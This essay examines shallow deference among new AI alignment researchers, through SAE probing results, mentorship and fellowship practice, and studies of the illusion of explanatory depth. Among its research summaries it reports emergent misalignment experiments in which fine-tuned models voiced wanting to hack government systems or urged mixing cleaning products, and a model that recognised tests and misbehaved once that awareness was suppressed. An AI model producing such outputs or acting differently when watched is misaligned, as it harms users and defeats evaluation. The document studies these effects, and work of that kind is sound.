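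SAEs were the "hot topic" of the field for a year and a half, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, yet few studies rigorously compared them with simpler methods. Most relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructed the model's activations. Anyone who treated better reconstruction as progress was assuming that it meant the SAE had also found features closer to the model's own.

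### A prediction that failed

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs on a practical task. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They expected a detector built from a few readable features to pick up fewer accidental quirks of the training examples, and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

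They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, using jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but just asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information the task needed.

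The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the team's harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have exploited that difference.

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, though they wouldn't have done so because of this experiment alone. Other groups had also reported disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which Nanda co-authored, found that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data.

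The DeepMind team speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, but did not call them useless. It suggested that the failure might have occurred because the model had no single concept of harmful intent, or because it had one that the SAE failed to learn. The team said it might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on their main faults.

This is roughly what Hatano and Inagaki would expect of adaptive experts. The team had a reason for using SAEs, derived a prediction from it, and changed its plans after the prediction failed. But Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, criticizes how long this took. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by tracking how accurately the SAEs reconstructed a model's activity instead of how well they did on useful tasks. It never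 knew how small the reconstruction error needed to be. People who understand a framing can still go a long time without testing its main assumption.

### Random networks and unreliable scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores meant that an SAE had found what a model had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on language models whose learned parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They then used a common test in which another language model describes a feature and tries to predict where it will be active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

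Anthropic's 2023 study had included a similar check on one-layer models, and its scores had separated trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random models with 70 million parameters, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed at nearly 7 billion. Someone who knew only that the method had passed the check would not have known it might fail on a larger model.

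However, features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while features from trained models became less tied to single words in the later layers. The SAEs may therefore have found something real that the score did not measure.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to where they had randomly started. Ordinary SAEs did little or no better than these restricted ones:

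| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rebuilt activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This does not prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because one of the restricted versions still had some room to learn. It could turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees. But Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two tests, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variation in the data, yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

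Meanwhile, researchers had been proposing new sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs and choosing between them by small differences in scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the standard tests and found that two of the scores could fall during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, from different random starting points, and on several tests a different design scored best each time. Chanin warns that such unreliable tests lead researchers to put effort into changes that only look like improvements.

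These changes resemble the small adjustments that Hatano and Inagaki expect from someone who doesn't know why a method works. But newcomers were not the only people making them, since Nanda co-wrote the papers that introduced two of the best-known designs. An expert without a reliable test may also have little choice but to change something and see what happens.

### What people did after the setback

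Research on SAEs has continued. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, many from 2026. It recommends starting with an ordinary probe if the researcher already knows what she wants to detect, and with a direction taken from the model's raw activity if she wants to control what the model does. In one comparison, such a direction scored 84.5 at making a model answer in a chosen language, while the SAE version scored 42.3, although the two worked at different layers. SAEs are more attractive for discovering something unexpected or for using the same set of features to answer many questions.

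Some companies also still use the method. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls it a valuable tool. Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists a project that put SAE probes into production at the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information.

Google DeepMind's team moved towards practical problems, and it admires one that came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model, had shown no misalignment in a set of existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

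The team now advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks, and then check any insight on an objective task. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Nanda had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in the field to a "high chance of medium big deal", according to the summary of his interview with Wiblin.

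The people who led the move away from SAEs had helped make them popular, so it is hard to accuse them of shallow deference. This kind of self-criticism may be common in the field. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a song that mocks SAEs, suggests that interpretability researchers do more "hand-wringing" about their methods than anyone else in AI.

There is much less evidence about the people who followed them. They may have made the same reasonable bet as their mentors, or only joined a popular topic. Counting who stayed and who left after March 2025 would not show which, because leaving can be as imitative as joining. Suppose Ines's mentor trained SAEs until that spring and then switched to linear probes. Ines may have learned only that sensible people now use probes. A fellow who understood the result would know that it concerned a concept the researchers had already chosen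 and had labelled examples of. She might still try an SAE on a model that was misbehaving for reasons nobody had guessed.

### Follow-ups to emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered that a model they had trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. This effect, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, became known as emergent misalignment. Other researchers soon produced it with different training data, including answers that expressed unusual aesthetic preferences.

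Follow-up papers on a fashionable effect can establish what it depends on, though a run of similar ones might also be imitative research. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found the effect in a model with only about a billion parameters, which gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time. The paper also tested whether the training method was responsible. That method allowed only a restricted kind of change to the model, which might have forced it to learn general misbehaviour instead of a narrow habit. Two larger models trained without the restriction still gave misaligned answers, up to 36% of the time for one and 10% for the other.

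*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* sought simple examples for studying the mechanism. A commenter questioned whether the misbehaviour was "broad", because much of it came in response to requests for open-ended advice. The reply was that this depended on definitions.

J Bostock's *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (August 2025) parodied this line of work. Its title copies that of a chemistry paper about graphene, a form of carbon. Chemists had been adding one exotic material after another to graphene and reporting that it became a better catalyst. The chemistry paper reported the same improvement with bird droppings and argued that researchers should turn to something else.

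Bostock did the experiment in an afternoon, with Claude writing nearly all the code. Claude also wrote 200 short answers that were correct and harmless but mentioned excrement. For example, it answered a question about what one might find on a pavement with "dog poo". Bostock trained GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on these answers and then asked it the eight questions from the original study, 200 times each. A second model graded the responses. Harmful responses were rare but more common than before training. In some, the model wrote about wanting to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

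Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, suggested a control, because training on harmless data alone can produce 1–2% misaligned answers to these questions. Bostock then trained another copy on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful responses. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the odd answers had probably changed the model more. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training text, fell from about 6 to about 1 on the odd answers and from about 3 to about 1 on the ordinary ones. One reader also thought the average effect looked very small.

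In *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another forum user rewrote the answers in the language of non-dualism, a family of spiritual teachings that all things are one. The mess on the pavement became "the same awareness that appears as the walker". The loss started even higher, at about 7, but the model did not become as misaligned as Bostock's, so the size of the change is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The post concludes that the answer to Bostock's question appears to be no. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, another experimenter used about 2,000 helpful but profane answers and saw yet another pattern of misbehaviour.

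Commenters offered opposing explanations for Bostock's result. One suggested that the model was trained on little well-behaved chatbot text early on, so the good behaviour it learned later was unstable. Another suggested that it was trained on so much of this text that it took the odd answers as a sign that it was no longer supposed to act like a normal chatbot. The second commenter was a little worried that they could both explain the result so easily from opposite assumptions.

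Bostock made the joke because an effect reported in many papers probably appears easily in many settings. Once somebody has produced it with something ridiculous, researchers may stop being impressed and try to explain it. A reader thought the parody would be a good criticism if a huge number of papers had only varied the setting without a clear theory, but nobody in the discussion counted such papers. The follow-ups described here ruled out an explanation or found a limit to the effect, so they are useful replications even if researchers chose the topic because it was popular. Correctly predicting, before the experiment, which data would fail to produce the effect would be a better sign of understanding.

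### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

Researchers may also crowd into a topic because they can make visible progress on it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth argued that most of the field had done this. He compared its researchers to the drunk in an old joke who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't trust their other sources of information. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has modest results, so he carries on and his funders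 keep paying him. In Wentworth's view, Bob has done nothing about the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives, but progress on those problems is much harder to measure than whether he has produced something.

A field can become lopsided in this way without people copying each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 newcomers choose their problems independently, and 50 start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones. Each year, 30% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on tractable ones have enough results to continue. After three years, one or two people are still working on hard problems and about 26 on tractable ones, so 95% of the remaining researchers work on tractable problems.

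Wentworth also describes Carol, who gets far enough with Alice's problem to see its central difficulty. She can't think of a way to begin, so she turns back to something easier and justifies it afterwards. He thinks people like Carol most often don't ask whether the easier work helps, because those around them treat it as useful. This is much closer to shallow deference than anything Bob does.

Wentworth allows that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they mostly aren't and links to arguments elsewhere. His essay therefore explains a pattern that many researchers would deny exists. He also blames the field for recruiting ordinary science students, and thinks solving the hardest problems takes roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist.

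An organiser of ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth had praised as an exception, replied that blanket dismissal of mainstream research was unjustified. The organiser found SAEs exciting, considered work on debate vitally important, and thought any well-grounded theory of deep learning would need ordinary machine-learning experiments. Another researcher argued that people who reject the mainstream should show what their own ideas can do, because it is easy to fool oneself with a beautiful theory. A third participant defended part of Wentworth's case, arguing that theoretical work was more neglected, so an extra researcher would probably do more good there even if the mainstream work was also valuable.

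Smith and colleagues' experiment on harmful requests partly supports the ILIAD organiser. It studied a tractable problem on a current model and exposed a weakness in a popular method. Bob's choice of debate is therefore weak evidence of whether he is deferring. It would be more useful to ask him what his small experiments leave out, and what result would persuade him that debate won't work on more capable systems.

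### Advice that nobody meant to give

Newcomers can also copy the warning against easy problems. Olli Järviniemi describes doing so in *Part 2*, a post about LessWrong's research culture. He had picked up Yudkowsky's remark about working things out "using the null string as input", which means starting from nothing. He had also absorbed the claims that safety researchers avoid the hard problems in favour of safe, publishable ones and that repeated experiments are not enough for alignment.

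He took all this to mean that he should sit down and think about how to align a superintelligence. That put him off learning from earlier work, choosing projects of a manageable size, running experiments and starting with simplified versions of the problem. He ended up doing nothing, or work that had little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe.

Järviniemi stresses that he is reporting how the advice affected him, not what its authors meant, and he agrees with many of the points behind it. One commenter replied that people can read everything relevant and still develop their own arguments, and that switching to a problem where experiments are possible doesn't solve the original one.

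His account is a single self-report, but it clearly shows shallow deference. He had based his way of working on a few slogans without knowing where they stopped applying, and this led him away from the tractable problems that Wentworth thinks attract too many people. After he started on an alignment programme, he saw researchers rely heavily on earlier work, learn from experiments and make small improvements, and he came to think this was a good way to do research.

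## Mentors and fellowships: pressure to copy, and the case for copying

Järviniemi changed his mind about how to do research after he joined a programme and watched other people do it. Most newcomers learn in a similar way, by working on an experienced person's questions until they begin to see what makes a question good. Some of them keep working on the questions without ever learning the reasons behind them. People who run and attend fellowships disagree about how often this happens, and about whether newcomers copy their mentors too much or too little.

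### Conversations with 75 fellows

One researcher had one-to-one conversations with roughly 75 fellows from five programmes. GovAI and IAPS train people for AI policy, LASR trains technical researchers, and ERA and Pivotal do both. Some conversations were about careers or the fellow's project, and others were just chats. Occasionally they turned to a basic question, such as how hard alignment really is. The researcher would then usually admit that these questions were exhausting, and that they felt bad about finding them so because so much of everyone's work seemed to depend on the answers.

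The researcher came to think that a large fraction of fellows can't do any of the following:

- explain at least one threat model (an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe) with the mechanism worked out
- predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question
- write down their own threat model and notice where they are stuck, confused or deferring

"A large fraction" is the researcher's impression. They didn't test anybody or report a count. Most of the fellows worked on governance, and the researcher was less sure about technical ones. The researcher also said the description fit themselves, and admitted to projecting. People who ask for career advice may be less sure of themselves than those who don't, which would make the problem look more common than it is.

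Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has made a similar claim about MATS, saying that half the people at the end of the programme couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended two MATS cohorts thought this was "somewhat true", having met a few people in the later one who seemed never to have considered the question. But this participant found most of the others very concerned, and a poll suggested that a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky's latest book. This shows interest, though people can be worried about AI without being able to explain why.

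One reader of the post about the 75 fellows didn't see why the danger from AI should be hard to explain. The reader imagined people building something that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and can be copied cheaply. Human work would then be worth very little, people would no longer understand what was going on, and whatever was in charge wouldn't need them. At best, they would live on as pets. The reader could usually explain this to anyone who knew a little about evolution or colonial history.

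Other readers objected that people could stay in control of an AI that did what they asked. A fellow could learn this threat model in an afternoon and would then have the ability at the top of the list. But the reader mainly concluded that nobody should build superintelligence, which doesn't help Ines decide whether to work on probes. To judge her own project, she needs a threat model detailed enough to show where a lie detector would make a difference.

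### Why fellows don't stop to ask

The researcher blamed four features of fellowships, starting with how short they are. Eight to twelve weeks is barely enough to get a project going, so a fellow who spends three weeks checking whether the project makes sense may have nothing to present at the end.

Mentors are also part of the explanation, because most have an agenda and expect fellows to work on it. On this view, a good fellow completes a well-defined project without repeatedly questioning its assumptions. But practice varies a lot. The researcher thought a decent number of mentors let fellows do roughly what they liked. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes fellows as carrying out a project "of their choice", and in 2023 ERA's organisers tried to avoid making participants feel they had to agree with the organisers' views. Free choice may not solve the problem, since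 fellows can pick a fashionable topic even when no mentor pushes them towards it.

Fellows also need jobs, and an employer can read a paper or a report. A better understanding of alignment is much harder to put on a CV. The researcher thought good employers would value it, but suspected they struggle to test for it.

Finally, it is embarrassing to tell colleagues in a selective fellowship on AI risk that you don't know why AI is a risk. The most confused people are the least likely to admit it, which makes everyone else look surer than they are and adds to the pressure to hide confusion. One reader noticed that a fellow who says she doesn't know *why* superintelligence is dangerous has already accepted that it is. She might do better to say she doesn't know *whether* it is.

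The discussion of MATS suggested that how programmes choose people is another cause. One participant pointed out that individual mentors mostly decide what they want in a fellow, and that mentors increasingly want to run experiments. The participant later conceded that mentors may be short-sighted, because they choose whoever will get the current project done. A mentor with twelve weeks has reason to prefer a strong programmer to someone who keeps asking what the project is for.

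All these causes are plausible, but nobody seems to have compared programmes to see which matter. If lack of time were the main cause, people who stay for another 6 to 12 months of funded research should be much better at explaining their work than those who leave after 12 weeks. If mentors' agendas were the cause, fellows who choose their own projects should explain their work better than those who don't. Programmes could check both fairly easily.

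### An agenda without its purpose

One of the traps in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash, 2022) is working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding why it would help solve alignment as a whole. The examples are Circuits, an attempt to trace how small groups of connected neurons carry out a computation, and infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason when its picture of the world is incomplete.

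Akash gives two reasons for avoiding the trap. Such work does little to help newcomers form their own views, and it makes the research harder because they don't know what constraints a solution has to meet. Suppose Ines finds that her probe improves whenever she gives it a few hundred labelled lies from the model she is testing. Her mentor wants to use the probe to catch a model that is deceiving everyone, when nobody will have a list of that model's lies. If Ines doesn't know this, she may mistake the improvement for progress.

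Another trap is mistaking a senior researcher's way of dividing up the problem for a fact about it. Newcomers hear that alignment has an "inner" part (roughly, whether a system adopts the goal it was trained on) and an "outer" part (roughly, whether that was the right goal). They start trying to solve one of them without realising that the division is only a model.

The last trap on the list is spending years on courses and degrees in mathematics and computer science, though the post also warns against never learning the parts one needs. One reader asked how anyone could know that the advice produces good research, and not just people who resemble the researchers currently thought successful. The reader argued that nobody had come close to solving alignment, and that many of those who had made important contributions had spent years on a PhD. This is a fair objection to almost any advice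 on becoming an alignment researcher, including advice to think for oneself.

Some people doubt that a fellow needs to understand the purpose. In the discussion of MATS, one participant argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they have people to carry them out, and that someone could build useful tools for alignment research without believing in extinction risk. Another replied that a tool-builder who didn't care about the risk would probably find a better-paid job making AI more powerful. A third doubted that the field had many ideas likely to solve alignment.

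Part of this disagreement is about what the field needs from newcomers. If it mainly needs more workers, it can use people who defer on nearly everything, but newcomers need more understanding to come up with new ideas. *Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023), a collection of advice for junior researchers, takes the more ambitious view and quotes Abram Demski's hope that they will help solve the problem and not only follow directions.

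### What a mentor lends

Neel Nanda made the best case for copying when he was a junior researcher working on interpretability at Anthropic under Chris Olah. Other people had told him he must form his own view of AI safety, which he found very stressful. He came to think there were several reasons to have one, some much better than others.

He wasn't convinced that thinking for himself would make his beliefs more accurate. It seemed easy enough to find cleverer people who had thought about a question for longer, and to average their opinions. He cared more about the quality of his research and about motivation, because he found it hard to work on something he didn't believe in.

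Mentors help beginners do better research. A researcher makes many small decisions every day, such as which result to follow up and which oddity to ignore, and needs some idea of what is really going on to make them well. Beginners don't have this yet, and Nanda thinks the point of a mentor is to give them a conceptual framework, which they slowly absorb and then add to. He compares this to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Ines guesses which layer to examine, her mentor disagrees and says why, and after enough of these corrections she starts to guess right.

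On this account, understanding begins with deference. Nanda first thought AI seemed scary because intelligence matters and clever people were worried. Later he could explain how training might produce a system with goals its makers hadn't chosen, and why such a system might seek power. He still deferred on several parts of that argument, such as whether current methods would lead to very capable AI at all, but he could say which parts. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was still confused about a lot. He pointed out that PhD students take several years to form a view of one narrow subject, and he thought the question of whether AI threatens humanity was harder than most thesis topics.

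He also distinguishes good research from useful research. He thinks that in some areas of AI safety, people can do good work that does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. A mentor may therefore guide the daily decisions very well and still have picked the wrong agenda.

### Ten researchers, ten views

Nanda uses a toy example to show why it can make sense to adopt a view that is probably wrong. Ten good researchers all believe different things, and a newcomer can't tell who is right, so she should give each a 10% chance of being right. He thinks she will get much more done if she picks one at random, adopts that person's views completely and commits fully to their agenda than if she divides her effort among all ten.

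Some numbers show when this works. Suppose exactly one of the ten agendas is worthwhile, a fellowship lasts twelve weeks, and it takes four weeks to learn an agenda well enough to contribute. If the newcomer adopts one, she has eight productive weeks and a 10% chance of having spent them on the right agenda:

0.1 × (12 − 4) = 0.8 useful weeks, on average

If she divides her time equally, each agenda gets 1.2 weeks. She never finishes learning any of them, so she contributes nothing.

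The result depends heavily on those four weeks. In general, if *f*(*t*) is what she achieves in *t* weeks on the right agenda, she should adopt one view when *f*(12) ÷ 10 is greater than *f*(1.2). The answer changes with the shape of *f*:

| How results build up over time | Adopt one view | Divide time between ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for four weeks, then steadily | 0.8 | 0 |
| Steadily from the first day | 1.2 | 1.2 |
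| Fast at first, then slower (√*t*) | 0.35 | 1.10 |

Most research is probably closest to the top row, because beginners have a lot to learn before they can add anything. But the bottom row may describe a quick check of whether an idea is obviously flawed. If she gets most of the answer in the first few days, ten quick checks could be worth more than one long one.

The example also assumes that she can't tell the agendas apart. If she spends two weeks comparing them before she commits, she has six productive weeks left instead of eight, so the comparison is worthwhile if it raises her chance of choosing correctly from 10% to more than 13.3% (0.8 ÷ 6). That seems a small improvement to expect from two weeks of reading and conversation, but it may be hard to achieve in a field where senior people disagree so widely.

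The example also counts work on a wrong agenda as worthless, but a fellow may learn to run experiments there and use the skill elsewhere, which strengthens Nanda's case. It assumes, too, that one of the ten agendas is right. If none is, the case is weaker, because a newcomer who only chooses between existing agendas can't succeed.

A choice that suits one newcomer may not suit the field. If ten newcomers each choose one of the ten agendas at random, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that nobody is working on the right one. If they all follow the most famous researcher, the chance is 90%. If they arrange to take one each, it is zero. On average the right agenda gets eight useful weeks in every case, so crowding does no harm in this simple model, but it does if the tenth person on an agenda adds less than the first, which is usually true.

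Fellows choose from the projects mentors offer, so Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, treats each project on a fellowship's list as a bet. One researcher remembered that between a third and a half of the projects in the fifth MATS cohort were in mechanistic interpretability, and thought the field would now be in a worse state if strong engineers had kept going into it on the word of a few senior people. MATS later moved away from this concentration. Two interpretability researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote that students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients had also drawn some academics into the subject, as Transformer reports.

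Nanda's newcomer also has to remember that she chose a researcher at random. She acts as if that researcher were right while giving them a 10% chance of being right. Nanda says he tries hard to keep these two kinds of belief separate. A fellow who forgets the 10% ends up believing the researcher's views without meaning to.

### Too much deference or too little

In 2023 Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, responded in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* to the criticism that training programmes were filling the field with people who were too naive or too deferential. He wrote that the programme told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentors think without simply accepting their views. A month into the in-person part of the programme, fellows had to submit a plan naming the threat they were addressing and explaining how their project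 would help. Several had switched mentors when their interests changed.

In the discussion that followed, MATS described two opposite ways a field can fail. In the first, nobody learns the experts' models, and the field fills with naive, overconfident opinions. Newcomers try many things but keep making the same basic mistakes. MATS guards against this by choosing people who are good at learning from mentors. In the second, everyone learns the experts' models and defers to them, so the field gets stuck in its existing ways of thinking. MATS tries to prevent this by making fellows examine their assumptions and argue with each other.

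A commenter thought MATS was worrying too much about deference, and that a lot of poor work comes from beginners learning from other beginners rather than from someone experienced. They wanted deference and the accumulation of knowledge to be the default, with more mentors who were willing to teach and less attached to the idea that deference is bad.

MATS had said that fellows spend far more time with each other than with their mentors, and offered this as a protection against uncritical loyalty. If the commenter is right, beginners also pass on each other's mistakes during that time.

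Some evidence supports the commenter's view. According to Transformer, academics who work on language processing have complained that new interpretability researchers ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. These newcomers may defer a great deal to people inside their own community and hardly at all to anyone outside it.

The commenter's argument also depends on whether the field is making progress. If it is, the number of experienced people worth learning from will grow. Someone who thinks the main agendas are mistaken will see less value in passing them on. One adviser told the fellows of another programme not to trust their mentors, employers or funders to keep the real problem in view for them, because "they won't."

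A similar argument in effective altruism shows how hard it is to settle the matter with examples. One participant thought that people naturally give their own opinions too much weight, and so many in the movement still deferred too little. Another replied that some organisations had gone ahead against experienced people's advice and done a lot of good, and included FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was later convicted of fraud.

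### Protégés in other sciences

Older sciences have decades of records on who trained whom and what became of them. *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) uses records on nearly 40,000 scientists who published about 1.17 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

Famous mentors attract able students, so we would expect their students to do well. To control for this, Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who had similar records and reputations and whose protégés had similar prospects. In each group they looked for a mentor who had not yet won a scientific prize but later would. That mentor's protégés couldn't have benefited from the prize's prestige during their training, but they could have picked up whatever skill later won it.

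These protégés were two to four times as likely as their matched counterparts to win a prize, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. The effect is large, but such honours are rare. If one in a hundred of the matched counterparts won a prize, two to four in a hundred of these protégés would. The statistical models explained 34–44% of the variation in protégés' success.

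Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did best when they studied their own topics rather than their mentors' and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. Protégés of the future prizewinners were also more likely to pioneer a topic. Whatever they learned from these mentors seems to have been useful well beyond the mentors' own questions.

This fits Nanda's claim that a mentor passes on a way of making decisions, which a trainee can use elsewhere. It also supports his critics in part, because it counts against the idea that trainees should adopt their mentor's agenda.

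The study can't show that leaving a mentor's topics causes success. Very able people may be more likely both to find their own topics and to win prizes, and prize committees reward originality, so a protégé who did sound work on an old question would look less successful. Mentors who later won prizes may also have been better at spotting talent that the records don't show. The study followed whole careers in sciences where experiments usually reveal mistakes, so it isn't evidence that a fellow should leave her mentor's topic in the third week, or that originality leads to as much success in a field where good new ideas are hard to tell from bad ones.

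*Intellectual Synthesis in Mentorship Determines Success in Academic Careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and related fields, who had trained as graduate students and then as postdocs. Researchers were more likely to succeed if their two mentors had different expertise and they combined it in their own work. Postdoctoral mentors also seemed to matter more than graduate mentors. Again, this is only a correlation, and combining two kinds of expertise already takes some ability.

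John Wentworth made a similar guess about alignment after training around a dozen people at MATS one summer. He thought newcomers matured faster at organisations whose members held a variety of views about the problem than at those where most people shared one view. He also encouraged his trainees to switch to new problems and strategies, and most did. He offered no measurements, but his guess and the study of neuroscientists suggest that a trainee may gain more understanding from a second mentor than from agreeing further with the first.

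### When copying leads to understanding

The toy example also shows how a sensible start can lead to a dead end. Suppose the newcomer finishes her twelve weeks and gets funding for twelve more. If she stays with the same agenda, she has nothing new to learn first and can expect 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 useful weeks. If she switches, she spends another four weeks learning and can expect only 0.8. She should therefore stay, and the same calculation will favor staying next time.

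It changes only if she has learned something about the agenda itself. Suppose her experiments and reading lead her to lower her estimate of its chances from 10% to 5%, which raises each of the other nine to about 10.6%. Staying is now worth 0.6 useful weeks and switching 0.84, so she should switch. A fellow who learned the mentor's methods but not the reasons for them has no way to revise the 10%, and as she gets better at the work, she will have more reason to stay.

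A mentor can make shallow deference more or less likely in ordinary conversation. If Ines's mentor just tells her to use a later layer, she learns only which layer to use. If the mentor adds that earlier layers may not yet have combined the words into a claim that could be true or false, Ines can work out what to do with a different model. She can also recognize that an early layer working well would be evidence against her mentor's explanation.

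Ines also has to make some decisions alone. In the tenth week, her mentor is travelling and there is enough computing time left for one more experiment. She could repeat her test on a larger model, or try the probe on a model that has learned to mislead people without being instructed to. She picks the larger model because that is what the group usually does next. When her mentor gets back and asks why, she realises that only the other experiment could have shown the project wasn't working.

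## Signs of borrowed conviction

In the ninth week, Ines would have said she understood her project. She had worked on it for two months and could describe every step. She noticed the gap in her understanding only when her mentor came back and asked why she had chosen the larger model. Experiments on much simpler topics suggest that people often discover they understand less than they thought when asked to explain something.

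### Why people misjudge their own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood things such as zips and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. People first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

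In *You Do Not Think Alone*, the psychologist Steven Sloman told Cook that the first ratings averaged about the middle of the scale. After people tried to explain the items, their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (0.49). Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size puts about 69% of people below the original average, instead of 50%.

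They found little or no drop for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. People seem to overrate their knowledge of mechanisms in particular, perhaps because they mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it works. Much of what Ines needs to understand is a mechanism, such as how training could give a model its own goals or how a lie would show up in its layers. She could accurately report which papers she has read and still be wrong about whether she could explain them.

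Education doesn't necessarily cure this. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as thermodynamics, but not everyday ones, such as how WiFi works. Social expectations might also matter, since a fellow on an AI safety programme is supposed to know why AI is dangerous. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overestimated their understanding more for topics they thought one ought to know about. But when they tested this again with 255 students and events from national history, they found no direct effect.

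There is better evidence that people feel they understand more when somebody else does. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, described made-up scientific discoveries, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining how they worked. They told some people that scientists understood the discovery and others that scientists did not. The first group rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7 and the second at 1.79, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016).

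In a second experiment, some people read that scientists understood the discovery but had to keep the explanation secret. They rated their own understanding at 1.77, compared with 1.93 when the scientists could share what they knew and 1.63 when the scientists didn't understand it either. So it seems to matter whether people could, in principle, ask the scientists. Two more experiments tested other explanations, such as social pressure to claim understanding, and the effect remained, though the difference in the last one was only 0.20 (2.10 against 1.90). *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, reports the same effect in China, though Sloman worked on that study too.

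The differences are small, and all the ratings were low. But ratings were highest when people who understood the subject were nearby and happy to talk about it, as they are for newcomers in a fellowship. Chatbots may have a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that people will overrate their understanding more as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

### Whether explaining exposes the gap

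Other researchers have repeatedly found that people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something, but the researchers are less sure why. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. People lowered their ratings for both the device they had explained and the other five. In a later experiment, people who had tried to explain a zip also said they knew less about how snow forms.

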